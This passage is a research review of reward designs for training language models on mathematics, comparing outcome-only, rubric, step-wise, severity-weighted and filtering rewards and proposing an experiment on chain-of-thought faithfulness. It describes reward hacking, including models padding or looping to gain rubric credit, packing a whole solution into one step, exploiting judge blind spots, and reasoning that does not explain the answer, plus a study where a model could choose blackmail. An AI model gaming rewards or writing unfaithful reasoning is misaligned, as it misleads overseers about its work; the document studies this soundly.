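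There is also an argument that outcome-only rewards favour sound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for large groups under one main assumption, that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. With s, c and g as in the formula for lucky answers (the share of sound solutions, and the success rates of sound and unsound ones), the average advantages are

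- sound solutions: (1 − s)(c − g) / σ
- unsound solutions: −s(c − g) / σ.

If c is greater than g, the average advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones. In the earlier hard case, with s = 10%, c = 95% and g = 10%, the averages are +1.97 and −0.22. So the update favours sound reasoning even though nearly half of the right answers are lucky.

But the averages combine unsound methods that succeed at different rates. In this example, 18.5% of all solutions succeed, so any method with a higher success rate gets a positive advantage on average. A rarely used shortcut that works 40% of the time would get about +0.55. Once 60% of solutions are sound, the same shortcut falls below the group's average success rate and gets about −0.43. This would explain why flawed solutions can help a model early in training and hold it back later, as Ding and colleagues suggest.

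Wen and colleagues tested their claim on a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training. When only the answer counted, the untrained model caught up with the trained one given up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. When an AI judge also had to approve the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions. The judge may also have missed errors, as AI judges often do.

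In a separate training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the start. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning behind many of those answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that the reasoning behind right answers improved on problems the model could learn to solve but stayed poor on many others.

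Ding and colleagues' results look less favourable. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers still had flawed reasoning. The two findings are compatible. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, for example, right answers with sound reasoning would still triple, from 14% to 42% of all solutions. Some of the 30% may also be false alarms. Ding and colleagues found that weaker judges often objected to trivial things such as unsimplified fractions, and a judge that always flags some sound solutions would keep the share from falling.

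Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and it does for the logarithm equation. B's false rule always gives the correct answer, 2, while the sound method fails whenever the solver makes a mistake. An outcome-only reward would therefore favour the false rule on this problem, however many solutions the model wrote. If the right-hand side were 5 instead of 2, the reward would favour the sound method, because the false rule would give a wrong answer. Developers who check only the answer can avoid some of the damage by choosing problems on which common misconceptions give wrong answers.

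## Rewards that grade the reasoning

Developers can choose problems on which false rules give wrong answers, but only if they know which false rules to expect. They can instead grade the working during training, and four research teams have tried different ways to do this. Mang and colleagues score the whole solution, while Xie and colleagues score each step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scores proofs by the severity of their errors. Ye and colleagues use step scores only to choose which solutions to train on.

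### One score for the whole solution

Mang and colleagues call their scorer the Rubric Reward Model. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a ten-point marking scheme that must work for any valid method. Its instructions include an example scheme for proving that four points form a square, which gives one point for stating a strategy, six for calculating the properties the strategy needs, and three for drawing the conclusion.

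The scorer is a small model based on Qwen3-4B-Base. It reads the problem, the scheme and a solution, and gives a whole mark from 0 to 10, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1. Mang and colleagues trained it to copy Gemini's marks by giving it a reward of

1 − |s − t| / 10,

where s is its own mark and t is Gemini's. Gemini applied the schemes well, since a manual check of 1,320 of its marks found only 12 that were too high and 7 that were too low.

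The small scorer is less reliable. If every mark below 10 counts as a report of a flaw, its F1 score for finding flawed solutions is 0.69, better than a model that looked for flaws without a scheme (0.55) and a process reward model (0.38). But 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

Mang and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with this reward and another with an outcome-only reward. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had the right answer and reasoning that Gemini approved. On this measure, called Verified Pass@1024, the outcome-only model scored 26.7% and the rubric-trained model scored 62.6%. When only the answer counted, they scored 57.9% and 83.9%.

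A comparison with human labels suggests that Gemini didn't favour the rubric-trained model, even though it wrote the schemes, supplied the training marks and judged the result. Among correct answers whose reasoning people had called flawed, Gemini approved 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the outcome-only model. Even a small error rate matters over many attempts, because a judge that approves 3% of such answers has a 70% chance of approving at least one out of 40.

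The human labels also show a much smaller improvement on ordinary attempts. Both models wrote four solutions per problem.

| Training reward | Sound correct answers | Flawed correct answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained model produced about a fifth more sound answers but about as many flawed ones. The difference in the share of flawed answers is small enough to be due to chance.

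The kinds of flaw changed more. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions, since these leave more room for mistakes. A severity-weighted reward should produce this shift from miracle steps to harmless errors. But the counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the scheme. The rubric-trained model learned to get full marks, so the omission probably makes it look better than it is.

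Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the schemes from the benefit of learning from Gemini, a much stronger model. The scorer also stays fixed during training, so it may undervalue valid methods that the model discovers later.

### Credit for each step

Xie and colleagues attach each item in a marking scheme to a particular step, so a correct first line can earn credit even if the solution fails later. GPT-5 writes the schemes by comparing correct and failed solutions to the same problem. A "suggest" item describes a key step, a "pitfall" a likely error, and a "bonus" an optional insight. During training, an AI judge decides which items apply to a solution and where.

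The suggest items share a budget of +0.8, the pitfalls share −1.0 and the bonuses share +1.0. For example, one problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The scheme has three suggest items, worth about 0.27 each. The only pitfall, losing the 2 in the expansion, deducts 1.0, and the only bonus, finding the answer without solving for x and y, adds 1.0.

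These budgets don't measure severity. If GPT-5 had listed two pitfalls, each would deduct 0.5, even if one were a slip and the other a false rule. When a solution contains an error that the scheme doesn't anticipate, it loses only the credit for any key step the error spoils.

The training program then calculates an advantage for each step by comparing its total with the totals for the same step in the other attempts. It adds this to the usual advantage for the final answer. Suppose solutions A to D all combine the logarithms in step 1. A, C and D earn 0.2 for using the law correctly, while B triggers the only pitfall and loses 1.0.

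| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the answer | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage from step 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Total for the text of step 1 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.42 | +1.58 |

The update now discourages B's false rule even though B's answer is right. It still discourages A's correct use of the law, but less than an outcome-only reward would. As with marks for whole solutions, a larger penalty for B would change nothing here.

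Xie and colleagues compared this method with the single-score approach of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using the same marking schemes and judge for both. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks with step-wise rewards, 69.0% with single-score rewards, and 67.3% with a strong outcome-only method.

With step-wise rewards, 14 of 30 AIME 2025 solutions (46.7%) had a correct answer and no step that an AI judge marked wrong, compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) with single-score rewards. With so few solutions, chance could explain the difference. Two correct answers included a wrong step with single-score rewards and none did with step-wise rewards, but there were also none before training, when the model got only four answers right. Accuracy on the same competition was 49.1% with step-wise rewards and 43.2% with single-score rewards, which is firmer evidence because it averages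 32 attempts per problem.

The type of item made little difference. Step-wise training reached 71.4% with suggest items alone, 72.0% with pitfalls alone and 70.9% with bonuses alone. Linking credit to steps therefore seems to matter more than the balance between rewarding good steps and penalising errors.

### Looping and padding

A model can rewrite and recheck its work to get more rubric credit. Xie and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated step headings, or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

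| Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 | Looping solutions | Self-correction phrases per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Single-score rubric rewards | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Step-wise rubric rewards | 26.5% | 14.8 |

The model looped even more before training than after it, although Xie and colleagues blame the looping on the single-score reward. The increase in self-correction phrases is better evidence that the reward changed the model's behaviour. The comparison doesn't include a model rewarded only for outcomes, so some of that increase could come from reinforcement learning in general.

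On one geometry problem, the model trained with single scores wrote nearly 31,000 characters, revised its work 34 times and ran out of space before giving an answer. The model trained with step-wise rewards answered correctly in four steps and about 6,600 characters. Xie and colleagues think separate credit for each step helps a model commit to a finished step and move on.

A model can also exploit step-wise rewards. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing steps across attempts, the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, where every token received all the rubric credit. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%. The comparison prevents this because credit that every attempt earns for a step cancels out. Keeping the answer and rubric rewards separate mattered much less, since merging them still gave 72.1% accuracy.

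Another way to prevent padding is to change the weights of the rubric items. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that most items reward adding something, so each extra sentence is another chance to earn credit. In its method, a model raises the weight of items that forbid something, until breaking one loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by adding more. In mathematics, using a false rule would then lose at least as many points as the correct lines around it could earn.

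A stronger judge helps only with errors that the rubric covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges gave less undeserved credit. But when the rubric left out important faults, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

### Scoring proofs by severity

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the only one of the four designs that builds levels of severity into the reward. Its verifier, a model that judges proofs without a reference solution or a problem-specific scheme, gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps. D's harmless sign slip would probably get 0.5 and B's false rule 0. A doesn't clearly fit any level, because its method is sound but its answer is wrong.

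Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts score proofs on this scale, then trained the verifier with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. If the expert gives a proof 0, the verifier's reward is 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0 for a score of 1.

This rule encourages a verifier to choose the middle score when it is unsure. Suppose experts score 40% of a certain kind of proof as 0, 25% as 0.5 and 35% as 1. A verifier that can't tell these proofs apart does best by always giving 0.5, even though it is the least common score. Its average reward is then 0.625, compared with 0.525 for always giving 0.

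According to *ProofVerifier* (2026), verifiers often start out too willing to accept proofs, and training with right-or-wrong rewards can reinforce short acceptances instead of teaching the verifiers to find the decisive error.

A verifier rewarded only for its score can also correctly give a bad proof 0, justify this with an error that isn't there, and still get the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiply the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a correct score that rests only on invented flaws gets no reward.

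The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they partly measure how well the verifier learned to get high ratings from it. The meta-verifier's instructions also require it to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even when the proof has obvious errors, so only the score reward discourages the verifier from missing them.

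The model that writes proofs must also evaluate its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-evaluation score.

The self-evaluation score is high when the model's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the flaws it reports are real. The table shows the total reward for a model that evaluates itself accurately and for one that always claims a perfect proof.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Accurate self-evaluation | Claims a perfect proof |
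|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model earns some reward for admitting a fatal error, but more for fixing it. If its self-evaluation is accurate, reducing a fatal error to a minor one adds 0.38 to the reward, and removing the minor error adds another 0.38. The steps are less even on the olympiad proof scale of 0, 1, 6 and 7, where moving from "partial" (1) to "almost" (6) adds 5 of the 7 marks.

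Experts judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. But the system worked with 64 proofs at a time, checked each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on right-or-wrong scores, so its success isn't evidence for using three score levels.

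In the last two rounds of training, AI also replaced the human experts who labelled new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof was labelled 1. Repeated checks make it less likely that a flaw goes unnoticed, but a proof with a flaw that the verifier can't recognise still enters the training data as "complete and rigorous".

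### Filtering instead of scoring

Ye and colleagues first tried adding the average score from a process reward model to the outcome reward. In response, the model they were training wrote long, repetitive steps that raised its average score. Its accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, below the 49.9% from outcome-only training.

Their alternative, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), uses the step scores only to select solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each problem and the program keeps four, split as evenly as possible between right and wrong answers. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among the wrong ones, it keeps those with the lowest averages or chooses at random, depending on the version. A large penalty excludes most right answers written as a single step or as 30 or more steps. The selected solutions then get the ordinary outcome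 reward.

If the process reward model detects B's false rule, PROF will probably leave B out. The update then neither reinforces nor discourages the rule. PROF also can't drop a right answer unless there are more than two. When a model gets two of its eight attempts right, PROF keeps both, however bad the reasoning. The filter therefore has the least effect on hard problems, where lucky answers make up the largest share of correct ones.

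To check whether the filter finds correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, Ye and colleagues had Claude judge solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct answers. Discarding the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining answers were still flawed, and the filter also discarded roughly 44% of the sound ones.

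Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of correct answers from the trained PROF model and 8% from the trained outcome-only model, both far below 26%. If the two sets of problems are comparable, most of the improvement came from training that the two models shared. Accuracy was 51.7% with PROF, nearly two points higher than with outcome-only training.

Filtering also doesn't fully protect against gaming. When Ye and colleagues selected four solutions from increasingly large groups of up to 16, accuracy rose and then fell. A larger group gives the program more chances to pick solutions that the process reward model overrates.

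### Which judging errors matter in training

All four designs depend on judges that make mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' system, the judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76, and attached items to the same step as the annotators 80.7% of the time. When it chooses the wrong step, the reward goes to the wrong text. But replacing the judge with the much smaller Qwen3-4B lowered average accuracy only from 72.5% to 71.0%, still higher than with single-score rewards.

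*QED-Nano* (2026) explains that when each reward is compared with the group's average, adding the same number of marks to every solution doesn't affect training. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the effect of shrinking all the differences between marks by the same factor. Suppose a judge gives 2 marks plus half the deserved mark. The marks 5, 1, 5 and 5 for A to D become 4.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5, but B's advantage is −1.73 either way. A judge that would be too generous for an exam could therefore still be suitable for training.

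Grading errors that depend on the kind of mistake don't cancel. If the judge misses the false rule in B and gives the solution 6 marks, B's advantage becomes +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. The update then encourages the only solution with a false rule and discourages the rest.

Small random errors can also have large effects when all the solutions deserve the same mark. If they all deserve 5 but the judge gives one of them 4, that solution gets −1.73, the same as B got for a gap of four marks. A finer scale gives the judge more chances to make such errors.

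*CoRPO* (2025) provides some evidence for using fewer levels. It compares a scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with one that runs from 0 to 10. On tasks like those in training, the average score over 16 attempts was 0.56 with the coarser scale and 0.37 with the finer one. The coarser scale also has a wider gap in the middle, so the number of levels may not explain the whole difference.

A reward with too few levels can leave a hard problem with no training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that partial credit avoids this but is easier to game, and recommends rewarding intermediate steps only when each one can be checked independently.

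### Do the severity weights matter?

Several systems from 2026 treat serious and minor errors differently. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains AI agents to make forecasts. A separate pass-or-fail check severely penalizes invented facts or invalid probabilities, while ordinary tool errors only lower the rubric score. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into four classes with increasing weights, then shifts weight towards those the model keeps failing.

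Direct comparisons of weights are harder to find, and the closest ones don't isolate severity. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compares fixed weights with weights that a judge chooses for each task. Safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models, generally in favour of the fixed weights, and usefulness differed by at most one point. This suggests that adjusting weights for each task adds little, but both methods could give serious failures more weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doing so.

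A more relevant test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the wording of every criterion and triples the weight of those labelled critical, which make up 13.5% of the total. But it also gives no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria and negative weight to criteria that call for needless tests. Any effect on the trained model could come from these other changes.

In mathematics, Palandye and colleagues show that the choice of reward can affect the kinds of error a model makes. They trained very small models with different rewards and used GPT-4o to classify the errors. The model rewarded only for its steps often contradicted itself, while the model rewarded only for outcomes made more derivation and arithmetic errors. The model trained on a mixture of the two rewards made fewer catastrophic errors. None of these rewards gave serious errors more weight, so the comparison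 doesn't measure the effect of severity weighting.

The four main designs can't show this either, because each changes several things at once. The Rubric Reward Model brings in knowledge from Gemini, and step-wise rewards change where the credit goes. DeepSeekMath-V2 adds self-evaluation and repeated training of the verifier, while PROF changes which solutions the model learns from. None of the experiments compares two models whose training differs only in how heavily it penalizes a serious error.

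These rewards also measure whether the reasoning is valid rather than whether it is faithful, because the human annotators and AI judges saw only the written text. All the papers except DeepSeekMath-V2's still use "faithful" for what they hope to improve in the model's solutions.

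## How to test whether severity weighting changes faithfulness

An experiment can isolate the effect of severity weighting by training copies of one model that differ only in the penalty for each kind of error. It also has to measure faithfulness separately from validity, since a model can learn to write sounder arguments without relying on them more.

### Five rewards for the same model

Each arm of the experiment trains the same base model on the same problems with GRPO, but with a different reward:

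1. Outcome only: 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise.
2. Any error fails: 1 for a solution without errors and 0 otherwise.
3. Equal cost: a solution starts with 6 points and loses 2.5 for every error.
4. Severity-weighted: a solution starts with 6 points and loses 5 for a fatal error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.
5. Shuffled severity: the same deductions, but a program first shuffles the severity labels among all the errors in the group of solutions to a problem.

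A single AI judge lists the errors used for the last four rewards. Missing steps must count as errors, and a solution without a final answer should get a fixed low reward in every arm. Otherwise a model could avoid deductions by writing nothing.

Suppose the judge calls B's false rule fatal, A's wrong sum and C's missing check major, and D's sign slip minor. The last three rewards then give these advantages:

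| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity-weighted | +0.33 | −1.67 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| Shuffled severity, one possible draw | −1.67 | +0.33 | +1.00 | +0.33 |

When every error carries the same penalty, the model learns nothing from this group. Severity weights give it a strong signal, so any difference between the two arms could come from more varied rewards rather than from the severity information. The shuffled arm separates these explanations by assigning the same four advantages to solutions at random, so that each solution's advantage averages zero over many shuffles. If solutions contain several errors each, shuffling can slightly change the spread of rewards, so the researchers should record that spread in both the severity-weighted and shuffled arms.

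Random rewards can still change a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting evidence on their effect. One team found large gains on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for the Qwen-Math models but not for several other model families. A second team suspected that Qwen-Math had already been trained on the test problems, and a third found no consistent gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the open model OLMo-2 were trained on identical solutions with identical random rewards, and one improved more than the other. The effect of shuffled rewards therefore has to be measured on the specific model being tested.

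The researchers should also test the starting model, because a gap between the severity-weighted and equal-cost arms doesn't by itself show that ignoring severity harms anything. For example, in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), copies of a model whose rewards depended on their actions later gained 3.24 points more than copies with uninformative rewards. That could mean that the first kind of training helped or that the second did damage. Reference copies with no reward learning gained about as much as the copies with uninformative rewards, which points to a benefit rather than damage.

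### Problems, runs and judges

The problems should be new, to rule out memorised answers, and the model should solve between about 20% and 80% of them before training. Some should be like the logarithm equation, where a common false rule gives the right answer, because an outcome-only reward already discourages the false rule on other problems. The set should also include both problems the model can solve without written working and problems it can solve only with it, because Yu and colleagues found that training affected the two kinds differently.

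Each arm needs several training runs with different random seeds, which control the order of problems and the sampling of solutions. Using the same seeds in every arm makes the comparison fairer, and all other training settings should also match. The researchers should compare the arms twice, once after the same number of updates and once at the same accuracy.

The evaluation should also use a judge that wasn't used in training, preferably one from another developer. The model may have learned to exploit errors that the training judge misses, and that judge would miss them again in the evaluation. Both judges should first pass a planted-error test. For the evaluation judge, a useful variation from Taşaltı and colleagues replaces every occurrence of the right answer in a solution with the same wrong number. If the judge accepts this version more often than one with only the last line changed,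 it is rewarding consistency.

### Accuracy, severe errors and vague writing

A program can measure answer accuracy. To measure validity, two people who don't know which arm a solution came from should mark a random sample from every arm, including solutions with wrong answers. For each severity level (fatal, major and minor), they should report the share of solutions with at least one error at that level, because a single total could hide a switch from one fatal error to three minor ones.

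Testers should also count the statements in each solution that a marker could call true or false, such as "16 + 48 = 64" but not "simplify and solve". Shorter solutions give fewer chances for error, so cutting them from 20 such statements to 15 could lower the share of solutions with a severe error from 20% to about 15%, even if the model reasons no better.

Vague writing can also hide errors from a judge. Suppose 20% of solutions in each of two arms contain severe errors, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it catches 80% of the severe errors in the first arm but only 60% in the second, where the writing is vaguer, it will flag 24% of solutions in the first arm and 20% in the second. The second arm will look better even though severe errors are equally common in both. The human sample therefore has to be large enough to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each arm.

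The sufficiency test from Yu and colleagues is another check on vagueness. Their stricter version also deletes restatements of the question, because a model could otherwise pass by copying the question into its reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short

You can't tell whether reasoning is faithful just by reading it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) cautions that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound as long as researchers can see so little of a model's internal process. The alternative is to intervene and see whether the answer changes.

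Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. On a set of algebra word problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote any steps.

A model can also keep its answer after a cut because it had already finished the important steps, or because it can work out the rest. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that this can reverse the results of a related test, which removes one step at a time and treats larger changes in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Among correct answers in FaithCoT-Bench, reasoning that experts had called faithful scored 0.230, while reasoning they had called unfaithful scored 0.405. A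 score based on successive cuts was also reversed.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal on solutions they had made unfaithful by adding hints, so the experts' labels, which came from reading the text, may not be the problem. It seems safer to treat a change in this score as evidence that the model's dependence on its text has changed, without assuming that a higher score is better.

The same study found that when the answer was wrong, none of the calculated scores it tested, including these two, separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning detectably better than chance. An AI judge that read the reasoning did better than chance on wrong answers, but was less accurate than on right ones. So an arm with more wrong answers could get a different average for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The researchers should report results for right and wrong answers separately and rely mainly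 on the results for right answers.

### Altering one step

A more direct test is to change a step and let the model continue. If someone changes 16 + 48 = 64 to 16 + 48 = 54 in a correct solution to the logarithm equation, the model can carry on to 1.89, so its answer follows the altered step. It can also correct the mistake in writing and answer 2. Or it can leave the mistake in place and still answer 2, in which case the text doesn't explain the answer.

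The third response is common when the planted error is obvious. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 were planted in solutions to school word problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models still reached the right answer, without correcting the error in the text, 55% to 78% of the time. When the models' own reasoning was wrong, they reached the right answer only 7% to 11% of the time. Planted errors can therefore make a model look much less faithful than it is in ordinary use.

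In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios where a model could choose blackmail. They found that sentences they wrote themselves had small and unstable effects on the model's decision, while sentences sampled from the model at the same point had larger effects. An altered step should therefore come from one of the model's own attempts at the problem where possible. They also found that a removed idea often reappears later in the text, so someone has to check that the alteration survived.

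Some models change their answer after any disturbance. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, handles this by combining two kinds of edit:

score = ½ × (share of meaningful edits that change the answer) + ½ × (1 − share of harmless rewordings that change it).

A model that changes its answer after every edit gets 0.5, and so does one that never changes it.

Altering a step is probably the best main test. The main score would be the share of altered solutions in which the final answer either follows from the altered step or comes after a written correction. Corrections should count because a severity-weighted reward may make a model better at noticing errors, and this improvement would otherwise look like a loss of faithfulness. Harmless rewordings provide a separate check.

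### Adding a hint

A hint test checks whether a model discloses an outside influence on its answer. Researchers ask each question with and without a note such as "a professor thinks the answer is 3", where 3 is wrong. They keep the cases in which the note changed the answer to 3 and count how often the reasoning mentions the note as a reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used several kinds of hint and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, so researchers must decide beforehand which text counts.

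The result also depends heavily on which classifier decides whether a mention counts. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. The test should therefore apply the same two classifiers to every arm, and a difference that appears under only one of them is weak evidence.

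Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a solution which doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the solutions that failed the hint test passed another faithfulness test. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. This doesn't show that the model usually mentions the hint, because a model that did so in only 13% of attempts would reach the same figure. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata.

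The hint test is also weaker if training makes one arm harder to mislead, because the hint will then change fewer of that arm's answers, and those may be answers to unusual questions. The report should give the share of answers that the hint changed as well as the disclosure rate.

### Asking for the answer alone

The last test compares the model's accuracy when it writes out its steps with its accuracy when it gives only an answer. A small gap suggests that the model doesn't need the steps. For example, the small model that Mang and colleagues tested could often produce the right answer without them.

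But a model may use steps that it doesn't need. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, writing out the working raised accuracy on a set of logic questions only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting the working short changed more answers on those questions than on six of the other seven tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that a weak model can look unfaithful just because it prefers a particular answer option, and that measured unfaithfulness rose with accuracy after correcting for this preference. Questions without answer options avoid the effect of that preference, and comparing arms at equal accuracy reduces the effect of accuracy.

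These four tests can give different results, so the researchers should report each one. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one test and checked whether they improved on others. Among four tests that cut, alter, reword or replace the reasoning, training on one improved results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one data set and 51 of 72 on a second.

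### Can the tests detect a known change?

If all five arms score the same, the tests may be too crude to detect a difference. Two extra models can help rule this out. One learns to justify answers it already has. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train it by putting the answer in the question. The other gets an outcome reward plus a bonus for a high score when its reasoning is cut short. Yu and colleagues found that this bonus raised the score without reducing accuracy.

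The tests should rank the first model low and the second high. This is only a minimum requirement, because Angdembay and colleagues found that reasoning from models told to answer first didn't resemble reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. None of the five main rewards should include a faithfulness score, because *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that a reward for consistent reasoning led models that read images to adopt shortcuts.

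*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries another check, editing what a model knows so that one of two explanations should be faithful and the other unfaithful. The edits seemed to work well for fact-checking but poorly for analogies, so this method needs testing on mathematics before anyone uses it there.

### How many solutions and training runs?

Suppose severity weighting reduces the share of solutions with severe errors from 20% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

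n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent solutions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900.

That figure holds only if the judge marks perfectly. Suppose the judge catches 80% of solutions with severe errors and falsely flags 10% of the rest. If the true share with severe errors is p, it flags 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p of all solutions. True shares of 20% and 15% then become 24% and 20.5%, so a difference of 5 points shrinks to 3.5. The smaller difference alone doubles the number of solutions needed, since 1/0.7² is 2.04. The extra noise from false flags raises that number to about 2,200.

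As in Trojan-Bench, solutions to the same problem aren't independent. With eight solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the test needs 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as many solutions as it would if they were independent.

| Marking | One solution per problem | Eight solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 900 | 2,200 |
| Judge with the error rates above | 2,200 | 5,300 |

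The right-hand column is conservative because all the arms answer the same problems, so some of the variation between problems cancels out. Researchers can account for clustering in the analysis with a bootstrap that resamples whole problems, each with all its solutions.

More solutions can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose the severe-error rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs with the same reward but different seeds. With one run per arm, a test that treats 900 solutions as independent would report a significant difference about 45% of the time even if the rewards had identical effects. Under the same assumption and with perfect marking, ten runs per arm with about 270 independent solutions per run would give the intended 80% power. Fewer than about seven runs per arm could not reach that power with any number of solutions.

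Ten runs in each of five arms makes 50 training runs. If that is too many, the first two arms can have fewer runs, because the key comparisons are between the equal-cost, severity-weighted and shuffled arms. Before setting these numbers, the researchers should run a pilot to estimate how much results vary between runs.

Detecting a rise in the main score from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 independent solutions per arm. Showing that two arms differ by less than 5 points takes about 2,000 per arm, even if their true scores are identical. Variation between runs increases both numbers. The faithfulness tests need a separate sample-size calculation.

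### Deciding in advance what the results mean

This experiment tests whether rewards that ignore severity harm faithfulness. Before training starts, the researchers should publish their choice of main score, the smallest difference that matters and the conclusion they will draw from each possible result. In the table below, a lead means an advantage of at least 5 points on the main score, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. Two arms count as equal only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

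| Result | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| The weighted arm leads both the equal-cost and shuffled arms, and the equal-cost arm falls clearly below the starting model | Supports it |
| The weighted arm leads both, but the equal-cost arm doesn't fall | Weakens it: weighting helps, but ignoring severity does no visible harm |
| The weighted arm leads the equal-cost arm but equals the shuffled arm | Weakens it: varied rewards explain the lead |
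| Severe errors fall in the weighted arm, but its faithfulness equals that of the other two | Refutes it for this model and these problems |
| The equal-cost and shuffled arms both lead the weighted arm | Refutes it for this model and these problems |
| The tests fail on the two extra models, severe errors don't fall, or the intervals are too wide | Settles nothing |

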